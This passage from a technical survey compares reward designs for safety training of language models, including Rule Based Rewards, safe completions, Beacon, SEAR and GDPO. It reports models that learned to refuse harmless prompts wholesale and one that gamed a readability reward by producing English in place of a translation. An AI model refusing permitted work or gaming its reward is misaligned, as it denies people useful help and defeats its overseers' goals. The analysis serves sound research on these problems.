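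To test whether safety data made the model less useful, Meta fine-tuned six versions on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. As safety data increased, safety scores rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. False refusals also rose, but the average helpfulness score did not reflect this. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

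These results fit Llama 2's high refusal rate on XSTest. The six versions used the same reward rule but different data, so comparing them doesn't show how much the switch helped or hurt.

### Scoring each response against rules

OpenAI tried a different approach in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. They added a second score based on simple statements about the response, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user or complies with the request. A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

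$$
R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.
$$

A program labels each prompt, and the label determines which statements are desired. "Hard refusal" prompts, such as requests for malware, should get a brief apology and a refusal. "Soft refusal" prompts, which mostly concern self-harm, should get sympathy and encouragement to seek help. "Comply" prompts should get an answer, so refusing one lowers the reward.

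To choose the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a language model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised the average of

$$
\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse})-R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)
$$

over pairs of these responses. The loss for a pair reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1. The weights therefore only have to be large enough to overrule the helpfulness model where it ranks the responses wrongly.

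The researchers trained a large model with PPO in three ways, and team members judged the responses without knowing which version had produced each one.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

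The rules removed more than half of the unsafe responses and lowered compliance by about one point. One prompt was a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained on human safety comparisons refused, while the one trained with rules answered. Scores on four general tests, including MMLU, changed little. The rules gave less protection than the human data on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Automatic grading found no unsafe content in 96.0% of responses from the model trained with rules, compared with 99.8% from the model trained on human data.

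The human-data model in the table was a second attempt. The first achieved a "perfect" safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for harmless prompts, only a third of which included a refusal as a bad example. Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model gave refusals of harmless prompts almost the same score as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training comparisons and the rest were about helpfulness. The researchers fixed this by including a refusal as a bad example for every harmless prompt.

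Utility clearly collapsed here even though the reward was mostly about helpfulness. The outcome depended on whether a refusal scored lower than a useful answer on the prompts the model was likely to refuse.

Another experiment supports this. The researchers removed the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and kept only the rules. In a medium-sized model, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 93.7% to 91.3%, a difference not much larger than the measurement error. (These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped, as its main text implies.) The rules already penalised refusals of harmless prompts, which seems to be the main reason the share fell so little. *InvThink*'s refusal penalty had a much smaller effect, possibly because fewer of its training prompts called for an answer than in this experiment, where nearly half of the safety-related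 prompts did.

The size of the weights matters too. Mu and colleagues also set the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response down to −1 for one with disallowed content. When they multiplied these weights by ten, the medium-sized model's share of responses without unsafe content rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on a capable grader. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons on harmless prompts, but in only 5.2% on prompts that called for a hard refusal. With the largest grader, these rates were 1.5% and 0.3%. A weak grader therefore made mistakes mainly on harmless prompts, and models trained with smaller graders refused more of them.

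### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Rule Based Rewards still depend on deciding in advance whether the model should refuse a prompt. OpenAI moved away from this with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

$$
r=h\cdot s.
$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and something in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score $h$ can be high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by explaining why it can't and offering safe alternatives.

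If a user asks how thieves steal cars, OpenAI's revised policy allows a broad overview of commonly known methods but not operational detail. The table uses invented scores to show how four possible responses rank when helpfulness is multiplied by safety.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
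| Broad overview | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Step-by-step guide | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The bare refusal ties for first place on safety alone, but it ranks well behind both the overview and the more constructive refusal when the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied. Adding the scores would work less well, because the guide would earn 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

The product also changes which differences group normalisation amplifies. In the earlier group of eight safe responses, two refusals scored slightly higher than six useful answers, so GRPO pushed the model towards refusing. If the refusals had a helpfulness of 0.1 and the answers 0.8, their rewards would be about 0.10 and 0.78. The refusals would get an advantage of −1.73 and the answers +0.58, so the update would push the model towards answering.

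Multiplying the two scores still lets helpfulness make up for a moderate safety violation. A fully detailed answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7, more than the refusal that offers alternatives. The method therefore relies on the safety scorer to give dangerous detail a very low score.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's, an OpenAI reasoning model. One model received the older refusal-based training and the other safe-completion training, and the researchers kept everything else the same as far as possible. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. They reported results separately for benign, malicious and "dual-use" prompts. A dual-use prompt has an unclear purpose and could serve a legitimate user or a harmful one.

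The safe-completion model gave more safe responses to dual-use prompts and about as many to benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, their helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal gets 1 and a response that educates the user about safety gets 2, so much of that gain probably came from better refusals.

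Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts, mainly about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. In the automatic grading, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit acts, although its unsafe responses tended to be less severe.

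The researchers also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5's share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence of the reward's effect. In the controlled pair, safety was equal on the biology prompts and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

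The effect of the older training shows in o3's answers to two prompts, which both asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. When the request was worded as a neutral engineering problem, o3 gave a full set of calculations, but it refused in one line when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give figures even for the neutral version, but it referred the user to fire regulations and manufacturers' data and offered a circuit template without numbers.

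The controlled experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards, because safe-completion training also begins with different examples to imitate. These teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. The comparison model was rewarded for refusing correctly, so the experiment measures an improvement over refusal training rather than over a safety-only reward.

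### Different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Beacon, the method from Chen and colleagues, keeps the safety-only reward but restricts it to harmful prompts. A public reward model, ArmoRM, scores each response for safety ($r_s$), utility ($r_u$) and honesty ($r_o$), taking both the reasoning and the final answer into account. The reward is

$$
R=F\cdot
\begin{cases}
r_s & \text{on harmful prompts},\\
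\min\!\Big(r_s,\ \dfrac{r_s+r_u+r_o}{3}\Big) & \text{on harmless prompts},
\end{cases}
$$

where $F$ is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a refusal of a harmless prompt scores 0.99 for safety, 0.10 for utility and 0.80 for honesty. Its reward is the mean of these scores, 0.63. A useful answer with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 gets 0.92. A useful but unsafe response with scores of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.90 would have a mean of 0.72, but the minimum reduces its reward to its safety score, 0.30.

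Beacon also adds a KL penalty on harmless prompts, which holds the policy close to its behaviour before safety training:

$$
J_{\text{harmless}}=J_{\text{GRPO}}-\lambda_b\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big).
$$

Chen and colleagues describe this as leaving the updates on harmful prompts unrestricted, but their GRPO objective already applies a KL penalty with a weight of 1 to every prompt. Since $\lambda_b$ is also 1, harmless prompts are restrained about twice as strongly as harmful ones. The penalty preserves the model's initial behaviour, so it would be less useful for a model that already refused too much.

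The other half of Beacon strengthens the safety signal. For each prompt, it pairs eight rollouts by advantage, matching the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then drops the pair with the smallest gap in advantage. On harmful prompts, the policy also learns to imitate a written safe response, which gives it a training signal even when all eight rollouts are unsafe.

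These safe responses come from another project, *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which had each starting model write its own training data. *ThinkSafe* put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, left harmless prompts unchanged, and kept the responses that Meta's Llama Guard 3 classified as safe. Fine-tuning on this data works well on some models even without reinforcement learning.

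The table compares each model before training, after standard GRPO and after Beacon. Reasoning is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Safe prompts refused, XSTest | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 38.2 | 0.8 | 74.5 |
| | GRPO | 32.6 | 0.8 | 75.7 |
| | Beacon | 3.2 | 1.2 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.1 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
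| | GRPO | 27.7 | 2.0 | 78.1 |
| | Beacon | 4.0 | 1.2 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | None | 57.0 | 1.2 | 69.2 |
| | GRPO | 31.9 | 6.4 | 67.5 |
| | Beacon | 30.9 | 0.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | None | 52.3 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| | GRPO | 18.8 | 25.6 | 63.3 |
| | Beacon | 20.9 | 0.4 | 67.9 |

With standard GRPO, the last model refused far more harmless prompts and lost 4.4 points of reasoning accuracy. More than half of that loss came from AIME, where its score fell from 47.5% to 37.9%. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers were refusals. Beacon removed nearly all the over-refusal and kept reasoning at its original level. It led to slightly more harmful answers than GRPO on HarmBench, but far fewer on two other sets of harmful requests.

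GRPO caused no extra refusals in Qwen3-4B, and reasoning improved slightly. Beacon had little over-refusal to remove there, so it mainly improved safety.

These baselines don't cleanly show the effect of a safety-only reward. Chen and colleagues describe a binary safety reward on harmful prompts for their preliminary study, but they don't specify the reward behind the GRPO results in the table, either in the main text or in the appendix. The 25.6% could come from a reward based on safety alone or from one that included other scores.

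Much of Beacon's safety gain on the Qwen models may come from the imitated responses. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the *ThinkSafe* data alone cut harmful answers on HarmBench to 9.1%, with 1.2% over-refusal. On the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the same fine-tuning left 40.2% of answers harmful, more than GRPO did. Llama Guard 3 selected the training responses and also graded harm in the main tests, which could have favoured Beacon, but GPT-6 and human graders got very similar results for Qwen3-8B.

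Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with some of Beacon's parts removed. The following table shows the share of safe XSTest prompts that each version refused.

| Parts included | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Rollout filtering | 10.2% |
| Filtering and safe responses to imitate | 14.4% |
| Both, plus the extra KL penalty | 7.8% |
| Both, plus the separate rewards | 6.6% |
| All four | 1.2% |

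The KL penalty and the separate rewards each roughly halved over-refusal, and together they almost eliminated it. However, standard GRPO had produced only 2.0% over-refusal on this model, so the parts of Beacon that strengthen safety had caused most of the over-refusal that these two removed. Each figure apparently comes from one run.

The safety figures in this experiment are harder to trust. The XSTest refusal rate makes up a quarter of the paper's average safety error, so a rate of 14.4% should contribute 3.6 points by itself, but the reported average for that version is only 2.36.

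Other evidence suggests that a helpfulness reward isn't always necessary. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trains models whose output passes through a safety filter. Its theory predicts that the reward needs a term for usefulness, but when models were trained on the guard model's feedback alone, helpfulness on benign prompts improved for all but the smallest. Helpfulness fell on harmful prompts, where a fall may be desirable.

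### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Beacon combines the reasoning and the answer in each of its scores. SEAR, the model from Kim and Kumar, scores them separately and, on harmful prompts, rewards them for opposite things. If $M$ is the highest category score from a moderation classifier, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, the rewards are

$$
r_h(z)=\min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_s(y)=1-M(y).
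$$

On harmless prompts, the reward for the whole response is the average of a general reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the model refused. The verdict, which makes up half of the reward, directly discourages over-refusal. The training set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

The idea came from a test in which Kim and Kumar gave four existing open models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely explored anything harmful in their reasoning, but when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar contrast this with mathematics, where a model can try a wrong approach and recover.

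Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and gave every token in the response the same total. The answers quickly became safe, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful throughout training. On harmless prompts, the reasoning also became more harmful and the answers became less helpful. They explain that answer safety is much easier to learn, so after it levelled off, the reward for harmful reasoning dominated training. Group normalisation probably contributed, because once every answer in a group is equally safe, only the reasoning scores differ, and GRPO scales even small differences up to the usual size.

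They next excluded any rollout whose answer already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. In the starting model, safe answers usually followed safe reasoning, so strengthening safe answers also strengthened the cautious reasoning before them.

A group of three rollouts shows why a single total causes trouble:

| Rollout | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Total |
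|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning, unsafe answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cautious reasoning, safe answer | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful reasoning, safe answer | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The first rollout's total is below the average of 1.03, so training lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the kind of reasoning the designers wanted. SEAR instead calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and answer tokens, each with its own mean and standard deviation. This gives the first rollout's reasoning a positive advantage and its answer a negative one. With this change, harmful reasoning increased to a moderate level and stayed there, while the answers remained safe.

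*RAPO* (2026) also scores reasoning and final responses separately, but adds the two scores into one GRPO reward. The safety reasoning scores −1, 0 or 1, and the final response scores −1 or 1, so good reasoning before a bad response gets the same total, zero, as bad reasoning before a good response. The conflict in SEAR should be less of a problem for *RAPO*, because its two scores normally favour the same kind of response.

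To evaluate SEAR, Kim and Kumar measured resistance to two jailbreak methods and compliance with harmless prompts that look dangerous, taken from XSTest, Fortress and FalseReject. They combined the two rates with a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained without any reward for harmful reasoning and 0.910 for the version with one combined total. The seven-billion-parameter TARS model scored 0.909, despite having more than four times as many parameters as SEAR.

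The combined number is a poor measure of balance. A quadratic mean favours unequal rates, so a model with 100% safety and 55% compliance would score 0.81, slightly more than one with 80% on both. A model that refused everything could still score 0.71. Kim and Kumar's chart of the two separate rates is better evidence, and it shows SEAR with the best trade-off of the models tested. Each result comes from averaging the weights of four training runs, because individual runs with opposing rewards can fluctuate. Kim and Kumar averaged their own baselines the same way, so the comparison with those is fair.

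SEAR also recovered better when harmful text replaced the start of its reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model trained without the harmful-reasoning reward. The version with one combined total scored 0.894, so most of this improvement did not require separate advantages.

The method produces reasoning that a developer might not want anyone to read. In one example, SEAR's reasoning describes a blackmail scheme in some detail before the model refuses. Such reasoning could be acceptable if users see only the answer, but it conflicts with rewards like the Qwen Team's, which require the reasoning to be safe too.

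### When the prompt has the wrong label

All the main designs except safe completions use a reward that depends on whether the prompt was labelled harmful in advance. Labelling mistakes have different effects in each design.

| Design | Harmless prompt labelled harmful | Harmful prompt labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Only safety counts | Only helpfulness counts, unless the safety score is below 0.15 |
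| Rule Based Rewards | Rules favour refusing and penalise complying | Rules penalise refusing, but also penalise disallowed content |
| Beacon | Only safety counts, and the policy imitates a safe response | The reward cannot exceed the safety score |
| SEAR | The answer earns credit only for safety | Only helpfulness counts, including credit for not refusing |

The first kind of mistake brings back the safety-only reward on exactly the requests that models already tend to refuse. It could be particularly damaging in Beacon because the *ThinkSafe* procedure tells the model that a prompt labelled harmful is harmful and that it should refuse. A guard that checks only for safety would accept the refusal, and the policy would learn to copy it.

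The second kind of mistake is most dangerous in SEAR, where the reward on harmless prompts contains no separate safety score, so a complete answer to a harmful request could earn a high reward. Beacon's minimum and the rules against disallowed content partly protect against this.

Label errors are common enough to matter. Mu and colleagues compared the automatic labels on their training prompts with human labels. People agreed with 85% of the "comply" labels, 90% of the "hard refusal" labels and 96% of the "soft refusal" labels. Disagreements probably cluster around borderline requests, so the error rate there may be much higher than these averages.

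How much damage the errors do depends partly on the algorithm. Suppose a share $e$ of some type of harmless prompt has the wrong label. On correctly labelled prompts, a useful answer outscores a refusal by $g$. On the mislabelled ones, the refusal outscores the answer by $d$. The policy can't see the labels, so if it treats these prompts alike, the average advantage of answering is

$$
(1-e)\,g-e\,d.
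$$

Training favours refusing when the mislabelled share $e$ exceeds $g/(g+d)$. If $g$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.03, that threshold is about 94%. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the sizes of both gaps. If the groups contain the same mix of refusals and answers, training then favours refusing when more than half of the prompts are mislabelled. With a binary safety scorer that accepts both responses, the rewards within each mislabelled group would be equal and would create no pressure to refuse.

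Dual-use prompts cause a deeper problem because better labelling can't resolve them. A licensed display company and someone building a weapon may ask an identically worded question about igniting fireworks. Whichever label a developer chooses, the reward will be wrong for some of the people who ask. A small change in wording can also change the label, and therefore the reward, even though the information requested is the same.

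Safe completions avoid part of this problem by applying one formula to every prompt and judging how much harm the response could enable. Each prompt still has a safety category that determines which part of the content policy applies. The policy also requires a refusal when the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Yuan and colleagues grouped their results by prompt intent, and they acknowledge that intent labels are subjective. Their classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, so some of the reported gains on malicious prompts may come from ambiguous ones.

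## Combining several scores in one group-relative update

Instead of using a label on the prompt to choose a reward, a developer can score every response for both safety and helpfulness. The simplest way to combine the two is scalarisation, which adds them with fixed weights:

$$
R=w\,S+(1-w)\,H.
$$

The scores can be combined into one reward as the weighted average $wS + (1-w)H$, where $S$ is the safety score, $H$ is the helpfulness score, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting $w$ to 1 gives the safety-only reward. The rubric average in RUBAS, from Loye and colleagues, is a version with four scores.

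### What a fixed weight chooses

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option dominates it, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto optimal options. Moving to a safer option on the frontier always means giving up some helpfulness.

The invented scores from the car theft example show how the safety weight $w$ determines which point on the frontier is chosen. The refusal with alternatives (1.00 for safety and 0.50 for helpfulness) dominates the bare refusal (1.00 and 0.10) and forms the frontier with the broad overview (0.95 and 0.80) and the step-by-step guide (0 and 1.00). The guide has the highest weighted sum when $w$ is below about 0.17, the overview when $w$ is between about 0.17 and 0.86, and the refusal with alternatives when $w$ is higher. The bare refusal ties for the highest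 sum only when $w$ is exactly 1.

Changing $w$ from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore doesn't change the best response, but a small change around 0.86 does. A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual. A weighted sum can also miss some responses on the frontier. For example, none of these responses dominates a vaguer overview that scores 0.96 and 0.60, but no weight makes that overview the best choice.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, used PPO to train one Mistral-7B model on a helpfulness reward alone and another on a safety reward alone. The table gives results on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, where scores can be negative.

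| Reward | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Safety only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |

The safety-only reward made nearly every response harmless, but helpfulness fell far below its starting point. Helpfulness also fell on a second dataset, from 5.75 to −2.53. Both datasets include harmful requests that the model may be right to refuse, so these figures don't measure over-refusal. The average of the two scores on PKU-SafeRLHF still rose from 2.06 to 2.92.

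### Four scores in one reward

*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used scalarisation with GRPO, giving equal weight to scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. The reward model, a small RoBERTa network trained on about 7,000 rated examples, rates each response from 0 to 1 on each of these qualities.

They then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 6,000 prompts designed to draw out unsafe behaviour, with four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The table shows average scores before and after training.

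| Model size | Safety | Politeness | Actionability | Meaningfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.42 → 0.70 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| 14 billion | 0.67 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 |

All four scores rose in every model. However, the scores come from the same reward model that guided the training, so part of the gain may reflect that model's errors. In a small blind test on the seven-billion-parameter model, three annotators preferred the trained version's responses in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%.

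The researchers also tried a reward model that predicts the combined score directly. With it, the smallest model reached 0.72 for safety, but its meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and it refused "a bit more often than necessary". They conclude that separate scores help keep the objectives balanced.

This experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion. The main method averages its four scores before GRPO computes any advantages, so both versions train on a single number. If both reward models were perfectly accurate, those numbers would be identical. The difference in results is small and must come from the reward models' errors or from chance. Li, Li and colleagues also do not report a refusal rate on harmless prompts.

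### Why the order of operations matters

GRPO can preserve the difference between two scores only if it normalises them before adding them. The table shows four responses to one question, with safety scored from 0 to 10 and helpfulness from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the advantages when GRPO adds the scores first and when it normalises each score within the group first.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Add first | Normalise first |
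|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 10 | 0.0 | +0.52 | −0.83 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 10 | 0.5 | +0.68 | +0.37 |
| Careful answer | 9 | 1.0 | +0.52 | +1.28 |
| Harmful guide | 2 | 1.0 | −1.73 | −0.81 |

When GRPO adds the scores before normalising, the safety score dominates the total because it varies much more. The bare refusal and the careful answer both total 10, so they get the same advantage even though the refusal is useless and the careful answer is fully helpful. Normalising each score before adding gives them all the same spread, and the careful answer then gets a much higher advantage.

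But the bare refusal now has a slightly lower advantage than the harmful guide. Scores with equal spread have equal influence, and a developer may not want this when one of them measures serious harm. Doubling the weight on the normalised safety score corrects the ranking in this example, with advantages of −2.53 for the guide, −0.16 for the bare refusal and +1.65 for the careful answer.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of the first effect. For a large group and two scores added together, the correlation between helpfulness and the advantage $A$ is

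$$
\operatorname{Corr}(H,A)=\frac{\sigma_H^2+\operatorname{Cov}(H,S)}{\sigma_H\,\sigma_{H+S}},
$$

where $\sigma_H$ is the standard deviation of helpfulness and $\sigma_{H+S}$ that of the total. If safety has a standard deviation of 5, helpfulness has one of 1, and the two are unrelated, the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with safety and only 0.20 with helpfulness.

The result is worse when safer responses tend to be less helpful. If the two scores have a correlation of −0.5, helpfulness has a correlation of −0.33 with the advantage, so training would tend to favour less helpful responses even though the reward includes helpfulness. If GRPO normalised the scores separately, each would have a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage.

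Ichihara and colleagues tested separate normalisation on English-to-Japanese translation, scored for accuracy and readability. Under standard GRPO, a Llama model raised its readability score at the expense of accuracy. In one example it produced simple English instead of Japanese, which met the readability target without doing the task, much as a model can meet a safety target by refusing everything. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred this model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of cases, and in 68.8% when the scores were normalised separately.

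### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed the same idea at NVIDIA. Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) calculates

$$
A_i=w_S\,\frac{S_i-\operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(S)}+w_H\,\frac{H_i-\operatorname{mean}(H)}{\operatorname{std}(H)}
$$

within each group, then normalises these totals across the whole batch so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

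The simplest example in the GDPO paper has two rollouts, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one rollout fails both tests, standard GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one test or two. GDPO gives the other rollout twice as much advantage for passing both tests as for passing one.

With equal weights, GDPO produces no signal when three rollouts each pass exactly one of the two tests, although Liu, Dong and colleagues also write that it preserves one. Every rollout that passes one test fails the other, so the two normalised scores cancel exactly. The same happens in a group made up of safe refusals and harmful but helpful answers, where the policy would learn which to prefer only if the weights were unequal.

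The experiments compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling and mathematics. The tool-calling reward combined a correctness score from −3 to 3 with a format score of 0 or 1. The mathematics reward gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens.

| Test | Model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
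| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better on every measure in the table, where the function-calling figures are averages of five runs. On programming tasks with three scores, models trained with GDPO wrote code with fewer bugs than those trained with GRPO, at similar pass rates. When Liu, Dong and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, as Dr. GRPO does, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never learned the tool-calling format. This fits the earlier example, since the correctness score varies over a much wider range than the format score.

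The mathematics runs also show the limits of reward weights. Both algorithms reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell at first. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the constraint.

Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of its responses now exceeded the limit. In safety training, the safety score is often the easy one to earn, so the equivalent would be to give credit for safety only when a response is also useful. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores, as OpenAI does, has a similar effect. On harmful prompts, this works only if a good refusal earns credit for helpfulness.

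None of these experiments used a safety score. In the earlier safety training comparison, Chen and colleagues found that GDPO made Qwen3-8B no safer than standard GRPO did. But they don't specify the rewards, and if they used only one score, GDPO had nothing to separate, so this result may be weak evidence about combining safety with helpfulness.

### When the scores disagree

In a more direct test, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *GD²PO*) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions with one reward model for usefulness and another for harmlessness. The average over both scores and three sets of test prompts was 5.43 with GRPO and 5.60 with GDPO. Both scores rose on all three sets. A three-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 5.76 with either algorithm.

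Some rollouts had a positive advantage on one score and a negative one on the other. These conflicts faded early in some tool-calling runs but persisted throughout training in the helpfulness and safety runs.

Their method, GD²PO, removes conflicting rollouts from the update. One version drops every rollout whose advantages have opposite signs. The other keeps a rollout if enough of its signal survives the addition:

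$$
\frac{|w_SA_S+w_HA_H|}{|w_SA_S|+|w_HA_H|}>\tau.
$$

Here $A_S$ and $A_H$ are the normalised safety and helpfulness scores, and $\tau$ was 0.8 in the safety experiments. The method also gives less weight to prompts that lose many rollouts. The stricter version raised the Qwen model's average to 5.70 and the Llama model's to 5.81.

In the group of four responses above, either version would keep only the careful answer. This is attractive on a borderline question, but it also removes the penalty on the harmful guide, because the guide's high helpfulness score conflicts with its low safety score. On clearly harmful prompts, most rollouts may be either helpful and unsafe or safe and unhelpful, so the filter could discard much of the safety signal. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary instructions, where this loss should matter less. They scored the results with the same reward models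 used in training and did not report refusal rates.

### Reweighting by behaviour

Advantages can also be unbalanced because one behaviour is much more common than another. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that can look up written safety rules before answering. During reinforcement learning, the models consulted the rules more and more often, whether or not they needed to.

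The reward gives 1.5 for a safe response to a harmful prompt. On a harmless but sensitive prompt, it gives 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for complying, so a refusal earns a third as much as a safe answer that complies. Separate terms penalise faulty lookups, invented rules and format errors.

Inverse frequency policy optimisation (IFPO) multiplies each rollout's GRPO advantage by

$$
w_i=\frac{(G/N_i)^{0.5}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (G/N_j)^{0.5}},
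$$

where $G$ is the group size and $N_i$ is the number of rollouts that made the same choice as rollout $i$, either consulting the rules or answering directly. Upper and lower bounds limit the weight. If six of eight rollouts consult the rules, each of those gets a weight of about 0.85, and each of the other two gets 1.46.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. All the reinforcement learning runs started from the model trained by imitation.

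| Training | Safety | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 6.0 | – |
| Imitation | 96.0 | 16.3 | 78.6 |
| GRPO | 99.1 | 4.4 | 76.5 |
| GRPO, with a lookup penalty | 98.7 | 5.5 | 74.5 |
| IFPO | 98.9 | 6.0 | 79.1 |

Most of the reduction in over-refusal came from reinforcement learning with a reward for compliance, since standard GRPO refused even less often than IFPO. IFPO's advantage was in reasoning, where it scored 2.6 points higher.

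The lookup penalty subtracted only 0.1 from the reward on sensitive prompts, but within 50 steps the model had stopped consulting the rules on those prompts altogether. Group normalisation can explain this. Once all the responses in a group earn full marks on the other scores, the 0.1 penalty is the only difference between them, so it determines the whole update.

The average over-refusal rate is the same after IFPO as before training, but refusals fell from 19.8% to 6.0% on the hard subset of OR-Bench and rose from 3.2% to 7.6% on XSTest. Wang and colleagues took the sensitive prompts they used for imitation from OR-Bench, so XSTest is the better test of whether the improvement generalises. They also used Qwen3Guard for both the reward and the evaluation.

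### Changing the balance after training

A fixed weight produces a model with one balance between safety and helpfulness. Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues, extends DPO to several kinds of preference. It avoids reinforcement learning, but a developer who wants several balances has to train a model for each.

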